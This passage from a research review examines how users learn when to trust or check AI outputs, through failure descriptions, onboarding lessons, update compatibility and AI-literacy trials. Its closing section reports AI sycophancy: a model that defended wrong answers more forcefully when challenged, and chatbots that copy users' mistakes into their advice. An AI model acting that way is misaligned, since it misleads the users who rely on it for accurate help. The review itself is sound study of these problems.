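Their experiment was a game about inspecting objects on an assembly line, with 25 players in each condition. A simulated AI system called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Players could accept its verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting earned them 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. Because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, players couldn't judge the objects themselves and had to learn when Marvin failed in order to make money.

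Players earned more when the error boundary was simple, for example when Marvin failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern. If Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no others, players still got better with practice. If it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the rest, players' share of correct choices stayed close to 50%.

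Players may have learned more in that last condition than their choices show. With these payoffs, accepting a verdict was worthwhile if the chance of an error was below 20%. For objects outside the pattern it was 15%, so accepting earned only 1 cent on average. Some players may have noticed the pattern but seen little point in accepting anything. Still, this condition is the most realistic of the four, because real models also make occasional mistakes outside their known weak spots.

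Even a simple pattern took a while to learn. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first concluded that only small red circles were a problem. The player then accepted several wrong verdicts on blue ones, and made far fewer mistakes after about round 45. One sentence of instruction could have prevented most of this. (The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players as likely spam, so ordinary users may learn more slowly.)

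### Descriptions beside the affected answers

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested telling people directly about an AI's failure patterns. They recruited 225 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, label satellite images or identify birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

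Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but did badly on two groups of five:

| Task | AI right on two of five | AI right on one of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel reviews | Reviews of fewer than 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

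The descriptions, such as a note that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item, appeared beside the ten affected items, so people didn't have to remember the pattern or recognise it themselves. The experiment therefore tested failure descriptions under favourable conditions, but it didn't test a lesson given in advance.

The descriptions helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People without the AI could tell the two species apart. Those who saw only its answers did significantly worse, but adding the descriptions removed this harm. On the satellite images, people were about 90% accurate without help and corrected the AI's errors without being prompted.

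The result for hotel reviews is more surprising. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. However, a review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite of its verdict is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed all ten of the AI's verdicts in the weak groups would have got seven right. The descriptions gave people all the information they needed to do this, but apparently they didn't realize it.

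Cabrera and colleagues also report that people relied more on the AI for the 20 ordinary items when descriptions flagged the ones where it tends to fail. That would be the opposite of blanket distrust, and it is plausible because flagging some items implies that the others are safer. But the evidence is thin, because people who saw descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers both did better on the ordinary items than people without the AI. In the review task, their gains were about 20 and 13 points respectively, judging from the published confidence intervals, and with about 25 people in each group, that difference could be chance.

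The experiment therefore found less overreliance in one of six groups and weak evidence of less underreliance elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as evidence that failure descriptions improved verification and appropriate reliance in all three tasks. Overall accuracy rose reliably in only two tasks, and only compared with people who had no AI. The experimenters also didn't record whether anyone checked an answer against another source.

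Descriptions did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests people can learn about specific failures without thinking less of the whole system.

### Examples chosen by an algorithm

Before people started work, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) taught them when to defer to the AI. The method assumes that people judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. For each question in a set with known answers, an algorithm works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. It then picks the example that would prevent the most mistakes if people applied what they learned from it to similar questions, adds it to the lesson, and repeats.

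In the experiment, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let an AI answer instead. Fifty people first worked through nine teaching questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer, then two contrasting examples and some words typical of the topic. They then wrote a rule about when to use the AI. Their rules stayed on the screen during the 15 test questions, so they didn't need to remember them.

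The AI was simulated to be always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The researchers had first analysed a leading real system but found only a few small areas of error. This is a reason for caution about the whole approach, because even in 2021 a good model's mistakes didn't fall neatly into groups that users could be taught to recognise.

Even though the AI's errors were perfectly consistent, only 25 of the 50 people wrote down the right rules. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. One such rule was that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was actually good at questions about musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Among 50 people who got examples picked by an older method, 14 found the right rules.

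A third group of 50 had no lesson but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which the taught groups could not. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit:

| | Lesson, AI's answer hidden | No lesson, AI's answer visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 58 | 58 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 49% |
| Score on questions left to the AI | 51 | 58 |
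| Score on questions people answered themselves | 68 | 58 |

The AI would have scored 47 if people had used it on every question. On the questions they left to the AI, the people who had the lesson therefore did only about four points better than if they had chosen those questions at random. They did better on the questions they answered themselves, so they may have learned more about when to trust themselves than about when to trust the AI.

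If the scores are read as shares of right answers, the taught group used about 60% of the AI's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones, compared with about 61% and 39% for the untaught group. The lesson was a poor substitute for seeing the answer. This comparison doesn't show that the lesson increased overreliance, because the groups also differed in whether they saw the answer.

People who had found the right rules scored 63 overall, compared with 54 for those who hadn't. They may simply have been better at this kind of task, and they didn't always follow their own rules. They scored only 53 on the questions they left to the AI.

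### Written rules and onboarding

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the rules, since half of the people couldn't work them out. Their algorithm starts with data on how well people do alone and when they choose to use the AI. It then looks for groups of similar inputs on which people would do better if they used the AI more often or less often than they do.

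The language model then describes each group. To sharpen the description, the algorithm searches for inputs outside the group that seem to fit it and inputs inside the group that don't. In one case, the first description of a group of photographs of empty highways at night didn't mention that the roads were empty. The description improved after the algorithm added a photograph of a busy city street as a counterexample.

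Everyone first practised the task and read a card about the AI's accuracy. Some then took a short course, called onboarding, with one lesson for each group of inputs. In each lesson, they answered an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the rule for that group, with accuracy figures for people and the AI, and looked through similar examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

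In the main test, people had to say whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light, with help from a real object detector. There were 50 people in each condition:

| | Correct answers | Used the AI's answer | Time per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 seconds |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 seconds |
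| People with AI after ten lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 seconds |

The 5.4-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) and is the best result for teaching users the failure patterns of a real AI system. The lessons made people use the AI more, so they did not cause blanket distrust.

Mozannar and colleagues don't report separately how often people accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones, so we can't tell whether both kinds of mistake became less common. Practice on ten examples with feedback may also have made people better at spotting blurred traffic lights. To test this, the researchers gave another group examples chosen by a different algorithm, without written rules. This group got 80.4% right, which was not significantly better than people who had no lessons. But the two groups that had lessons differed by only about two points, which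 could easily be due to chance, so practice remains a possible explanation.

The lessons didn't improve accuracy in a second test, which used multiple-choice exam questions and answers from GPT-3.5. Participants got 75.0% right without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants and that its explanations often included statements that it couldn't answer. Participants therefore already had a clue about which answers to doubt.

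Showing the rules as recommendations during the task didn't clearly help either. In the traffic-light test, people who took the lessons and saw recommendations used the AI's answer 66.5% of the time, but only 79.9% of their answers were correct. On the exam questions, people who saw recommendations without lessons got 69.8% right, while people who got neither scored 75.0%, though this difference could be due to chance.

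### When knowing a weak spot is useful

The mixed results make more sense in terms of what users can do about a failure. Suppose that a share q of all questions falls into a model's weak spot, where the model is right with probability m and the user alone is right with probability h. A user who would otherwise accept every answer gains

q × (h − m)

by ignoring the model in the weak spot. If h is smaller than m, the user should keep following the model even there. On the exam questions, people were right only 53% of the time without GPT-3.5, so it had to do very badly on a subject before ignoring it was worthwhile. With the woodpeckers, q was one sixth and m was 20%. If a person could identify 80% of them, knowing about the weak spot would be worth ten points.

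Users who can look things up can do better than rely on their own knowledge. For them, h is the chance that checking leads to the right answer, though the effort of checking reduces the gain.

People also have to recognise the weak spot before they know the answer. The card in the traffic-light test listed the detector's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on photographs with none. Someone trying to find out whether there is a traffic light can't use this, because they would need the answer to know which figure applies. An airline could easily make the same mistake by telling customers that its chatbot is unreliable about recently changed rules, since customers may not know which rules have changed.

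Finding real patterns is also difficult. In a simulation, Mozannar and colleagues planted strong and weak areas in the data and checked whether their algorithm recovered them. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored between 0.02 and 0.17. A lesson from a rough match can still help, as the traffic-light test suggests, but users may be taught a confidently stated rule about a pattern that only partly exists.

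### What people infer from one failure

Nobody can describe all of a chatbot's weak spots, so it matters whether a lesson about one helps users recognize others. The 2021 experiment provides a little evidence, because its nine examples left two of the 11 topics untaught. When people who had the lesson left questions on these two topics to the AI, they scored 43, compared with 51 on the taught topics. There were too few such questions to draw a conclusion. The researchers had also decided at random which topics the AI would get wrong, so learning about one topic gave people no information about the others.

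Real models' weaknesses are related to each other, so some generalisation is sensible. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers. People generalised in consistent ways that a computer program could predict, but the models didn't succeed and fail where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. This is probably because people see a capable model answer some questions correctly and then trust it on questions where it fails.

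This is a problem for prebunking because users may learn a different lesson from a demonstration than the teacher intended. After seeing a chatbot invent a citation, one person may conclude that it can't be trusted on academic subjects, while another may watch only for invented citations. Users in the betting game became distrustful too broadly, and those in Berlin didn't extend their checking far enough. However, the failures on easy and hard diagrams in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* suggest that people's expectations of a model don't always determine whether they use it.

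A lesson could limit wrong conclusions by showing where the failure stops. After seeing an invented citation, users might see a similar question that the model answers correctly from a document it has been given. Mozannar and colleagues used contrasts like this to write their rules, but they didn't test whether contrasts keep users from distrusting the model where it is reliable. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared subjects where errors are likely with subjects where they are not. So we don't know whether customers warned about errors on refund deadlines would check those answers more than answers about baggage.

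People can learn some of a language model's weaknesses without being taught them. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents could answer some questions on their own unless their team muted them, and wrong answers could cost points. Teams muted agents up to 30% more on subjects where AI did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on.

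Teams were often slow to mute agents, though, and 73% of the mutings came later than the best choice in hindsight. Some delay is unavoidable because a team has no reason to mute an agent before seeing it make errors, and an early lesson might help most during this period. But a team could also react to a single bad answer. When an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about Christ, the team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. Unlike most chatbot users, these players knew the subject and quickly learned the right answers.

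### When an update makes the lesson out of date

A lesson about a model's weak spots applies to one version of the model. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how updates affect users who have learned when to trust a system. It calls an update compatible to the extent that the new version still gets right what the old version got right. An update can make a system more accurate but make its users perform worse, because it introduces errors where they have learned to expect none.

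For example, suppose that a model gets 20 questions in every 100 wrong and that all 20 concern refunds. A user learns to check every answer about refunds and accept the rest. As before, a check takes five minutes and reveals any error, and an undetected error wastes an hour. Two updates then reduce the number of errors:

| Version | Errors in 20 refund answers | Errors in 80 other answers | Time lost if the user checks refund answers only | Time lost if the user accepts everything |
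| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 | 0 | 100 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| First update | 5 | 5 | 400 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Second update | 1 | 2 | 220 minutes | 180 minutes |

The first update halves the number of errors, but a user who follows the old lesson now loses four times as much time, because the five new errors are in answers they don't check. The lesson is still better than no lesson. After the second update it does harm, because the user spends 100 minutes checking refund answers to find a single error. Yet the second version is highly compatible with the original in Bansal and colleagues' sense, since it still gets right 78 of the 80 answers that the original got right. High compatibility limits new errors, but it doesn't stop users from wasting time checking for errors that have already been fixed.

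Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods didn't produce compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose penalizing new errors during training, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. The models they studied sort cases into categories, whereas an update to a chatbot that answers open questions can introduce new errors in many more places.

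Lessons about GPT-3.5's weak subjects would be a poor guide to a current model, which makes far fewer errors on such exam questions. New lessons also take more work to write as errors become rarer. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a developer who marks 1,000 answers will find about 20 errors. If a quarter of them share a pattern, the developer has five examples from which to write a rule, and the next update may make that rule obsolete.

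None of the experiments on failure patterns retested people weeks later or after a real update. If users did remember a lesson, they might keep applying it after the model no longer had the weakness. Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users new descriptions with each version. This would be easiest if the descriptions appeared beside the affected answers, because a developer could replace them without relying on users to forget what they learned about the old model.

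## Training courses for people who work with language models

A description of a model's weak spots goes out of date when the model changes. A course can aim to teach the habit of deciding whether to accept each answer, check it or ask an expert, which might last longer. Komissarov, whose February 2026 paper proposes inoculating people against AI errors, treats this decision as the foundation of AI literacy. Learners practise it by sorting tasks by risk, marking a birthday poem green and a clause in a legal contract red.

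### Being fooled and being told

Komissarov expects learners to go through three phases. In the first, enthusiasm, the AI impresses them and they trust what it produces. In the second, disillusionment, a failure has consequences for them, such as embarrassment over an invented citation. In the third, calibration, they trust the AI on some tasks and not on others. Komissarov's central claim is that instruction can't replace disillusionment, so a student whom a chatbot has fooled is better protected than one who has only heard that chatbots make things up.

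Komissarov bases this on McGuire's finding that refuting opposing arguments protects a belief better than adding reasons for it, and counts telling students about AI errors as merely adding reasons. That comparison doesn't fit the original experiments very well. McGuire's extra reasons supported what students already believed, whereas a warning about AI errors gives users reason to doubt their trust. McGuire also inoculated students by having them read two opposing arguments with rebuttals, which is a form of instruction, rather than by fooling them. In the medical analogy, falling for an invented citation is more like having a mild case of the disease than being vaccinated.

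The experiments with plant operators support the claim better, because experiencing missed alarms in training protected people against the next missed alarm far more than a warning alone did.

Komissarov's own evidence comes from an online programming course with 57 students in autumn 2025, co-taught by a voice agent built on Claude. The paper describes two of the students. One let the AI design a whole application, which then produced wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating" and afterwards accepted AI code only for individual functions, designed the overall structure alone and wrote tests. The other student asked the AI about a statistical method, and the AI praised it, but a classmate immediately saw a basic error in it. From then on, the student always asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking for approval.

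Both stories fit the three phases, but they cover two of the 57 students, and Komissarov may have noticed them because they suited the theory. The course had no control group and no validated measure of calibration before or after. Programmers also tend to start writing tests after their software fails in front of an audience, whoever wrote the code. Komissarov acknowledges the missing controls and measures and presents the paper as a theory for others to test.

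### The trial that would test the proposal

According to Komissarov, a proper test would randomly assign people to guided exposure to AI failures, instruction alone, or no lesson. It would need a validated measure of how well people calibrate their trust. After a delay, the researchers would observe the decisions people make when they use AI in practice. They would also test whether a lesson about one kind of failure helps with others.

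Komissarov wants the measure of calibration to resemble the scales that misinformation researchers use. Those scales are disputed, so it would be safer to count separately the right answers and the wrong answers that people reject. The group that gets instruction alone should also spend as long on its lesson as the group that sees failures, so that extra practice can't explain any difference between them.

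Observing real use is probably the hardest part, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, researchers would have to check about 4,000 answers to find 200 errors. They could plant errors instead, as in most experiments, but planting them in people's actual work would be hard to justify.

The trial would also have to be large. If 40% of people would follow a planted wrong answer after instruction alone and 30% would after guided exposure, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with one planted error per person. Three groups would require more than 1,000 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. Dividing the participants in Komissarov's course into three groups would have put 19 in each.

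Komissarov cites evidence that resistance to misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a reminder, so a test in the same week as the lesson would be weak evidence of lasting protection. No known trial has all of these features, but some have compared trained users with untrained ones, and one of those tested them after a delay.

### Consultants who had seen GPT-4 fail

The best-known comparison comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026), whose results were first released in September 2023. The study tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), using GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. About half of the consultants had to advise a fictitious company on which of its three brands to invest in. The company's spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but details in interviews with insiders changed it. The researchers designed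 the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material.

Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time on the task | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
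| Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the training as an overview of prompt engineering, or how to word requests to a model, and Blanchard and colleagues list it the same way in their review. But BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), reports that consultants about to do this task also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and that the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such problems. The consultants then practised with GPT-4 on a similar problem that they had just solved without it. So the experiment comes close to a controlled test of prebunking among professionals, although most readers of the journal article wouldn't know about the warning.

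The trained consultants did worst, though the difference between them and the untrained users of GPT-4 was not significant at the usual threshold (p between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on the analysis). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of training that runs from about one point better to 22 points worse. The training may have done no harm, but it is very unlikely to have helped substantially.

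Candelon and colleagues call the result puzzling and wonder whether training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. This is consistent with trained consultants finishing almost five minutes sooner than untrained ones, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. People who heeded the caution should have spent longer on the interviews. But the trained consultants may also have been faster because they had learned to use GPT-4 more efficiently. The experiment can't separate the effect of the caution from that of the prompting lesson, so perhaps the caution helped a little and the lesson did more harm.

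The other half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 did well. Training slightly raised the quality of their work, from 5.68 to 5.86 on a ten-point scale. The training seems to have taught people to get more out of GPT-4, which is useful as long as GPT-4 is right.

 

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings work when people can find the errors. Consultants working without AI usually found the right brand, so the trained group had the skill to catch the mistake. They also had an incentive, because their results counted towards their bonuses. Many told Candelon and colleagues that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing, which may have stopped capable people from checking further. The failure shown in the training may also have been too different from the one in the task, since seeing GPT-4 make reasoning errors gives people no particular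 reason to suspect that it has misinterpreted an interview.

Three out of five trained consultants gave the right answer, so Candelon and colleagues overstate the result when they write that even participants who had been warned did not challenge GPT-4's output. The test had a single question, on which GPT-4 was likely to mislead people, so it measured overreliance but not underreliance. A consultant who ignored GPT-4 entirely would have looked perfectly calibrated, yet the training still didn't help.

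### Physicians after a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

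Physicians who got only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some flawed ones. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did not affect the three cases with sound recommendations, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. But physicians who noticed an error may also have started to doubt good advice, and the averages can't separate the two effects. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, including most in each group, so participants did not generally avoid it.

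The trial shows that wrong advice still misleads physicians who have taken a fairly long course. It can't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or only ten. The course may not have included guided failures, since the registry entry required hands-on practice in prompting and in evaluating content but doesn't mention demonstrations of errors.

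A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same gap. Among the 58 trained physicians who completed it, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. This comparison shows the value of the model, not of the training, though the researchers take it as a sign of how badly physicians need AI education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. They may have rejected some of its correct advice or written less complete answers. A trial could measure a course's effect on how often physicians accept flawed advice or reject sound advice by training a randomly chosen half of them and then giving everyone both kinds of advice.

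### Pupils tested two days later

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained users two days after the training, the longest known delay in a controlled study of how an AI-literacy lesson affects behaviour. Of the 116 French pupils who took part, aged 13 to 15, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt.

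In the test, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that they could use or replace. The pupils didn't know that three of the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
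| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who had attended the workshop rejected more poor prompts without rejecting many more good ones. If we treat replacing a prompt as rejecting it, these averages give a d′ (how well pupils told poor prompts from good ones) of about 0.38 without the workshop and 0.62 with it, while c (their reluctance to reject prompts) falls from 0.62 to 0.35. So the pupils became more suspicious of prompts in general and perhaps also better at telling them apart. The improvement in telling them apart is uncertain because the workshop's effect didn't differ reliably between poor and good prompts (p = 0.228).

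Other results were more encouraging. Among pupils who had attended the workshop, judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt was good. These pupils also got modestly higher marks for their final answers.

Clerc and colleagues couldn't assign pupils at random, so they assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Their statistics account for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for similarities between pupils who share a class and a teacher, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than the rest, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

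The workshop also taught pupils to question prompts, and the test then invited them to do so. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources, so the study shows that a lesson can change how pupils use a chatbot two days later, but it does not show that pupils check facts more often. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru that reported a null result on overreliance.

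Other studies rely on what people say about themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, and afterwards rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group rated theirs (55.2 against 51.4). They were less likely to consider AI suitable for finding information, which could reflect better judgement or a general loss of trust. The experiment was about persuasion, so it didn't test whether they caught more errors. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' ratings of their own attitudes and skills did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot.

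*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports that people with higher AI literacy verified more (β = 0.33, a moderate association). Literacy had no reliable direct link with harmful overreliance once the analysis controlled for verification and similar habits. Literacy may help by getting people to check, but the results could also arise because careful people learn more about AI and check more.

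### Asking the chatbot again

Several of these courses encourage people to question the chatbot itself. Clerc and colleagues count follow-up questions as a success, and one of Komissarov's students learned to ask the AI for objections. Questioning the chatbot is easier than finding another source, but it isn't an independent check.

MIT Sloan describes a study of BCG consultants who tried to validate a language model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the more forcefully its replies supported its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. A consultant who had learned to question AI output could therefore end up more convinced of an error than one who hadn't questioned it.

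Users' own mistakes can also find their way into an AI's answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that this made both the advice and the users' final work worse. Lessons in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice, because the AI copied users' incorrect rankings less often, but the mistakes still spread. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training users may not be enough and that developers also need to change the systems. Until they do, a user who asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken belief about an airline's baggage rule may get agreement, whereas the airline's policy page will show the same rule however the user words the question.
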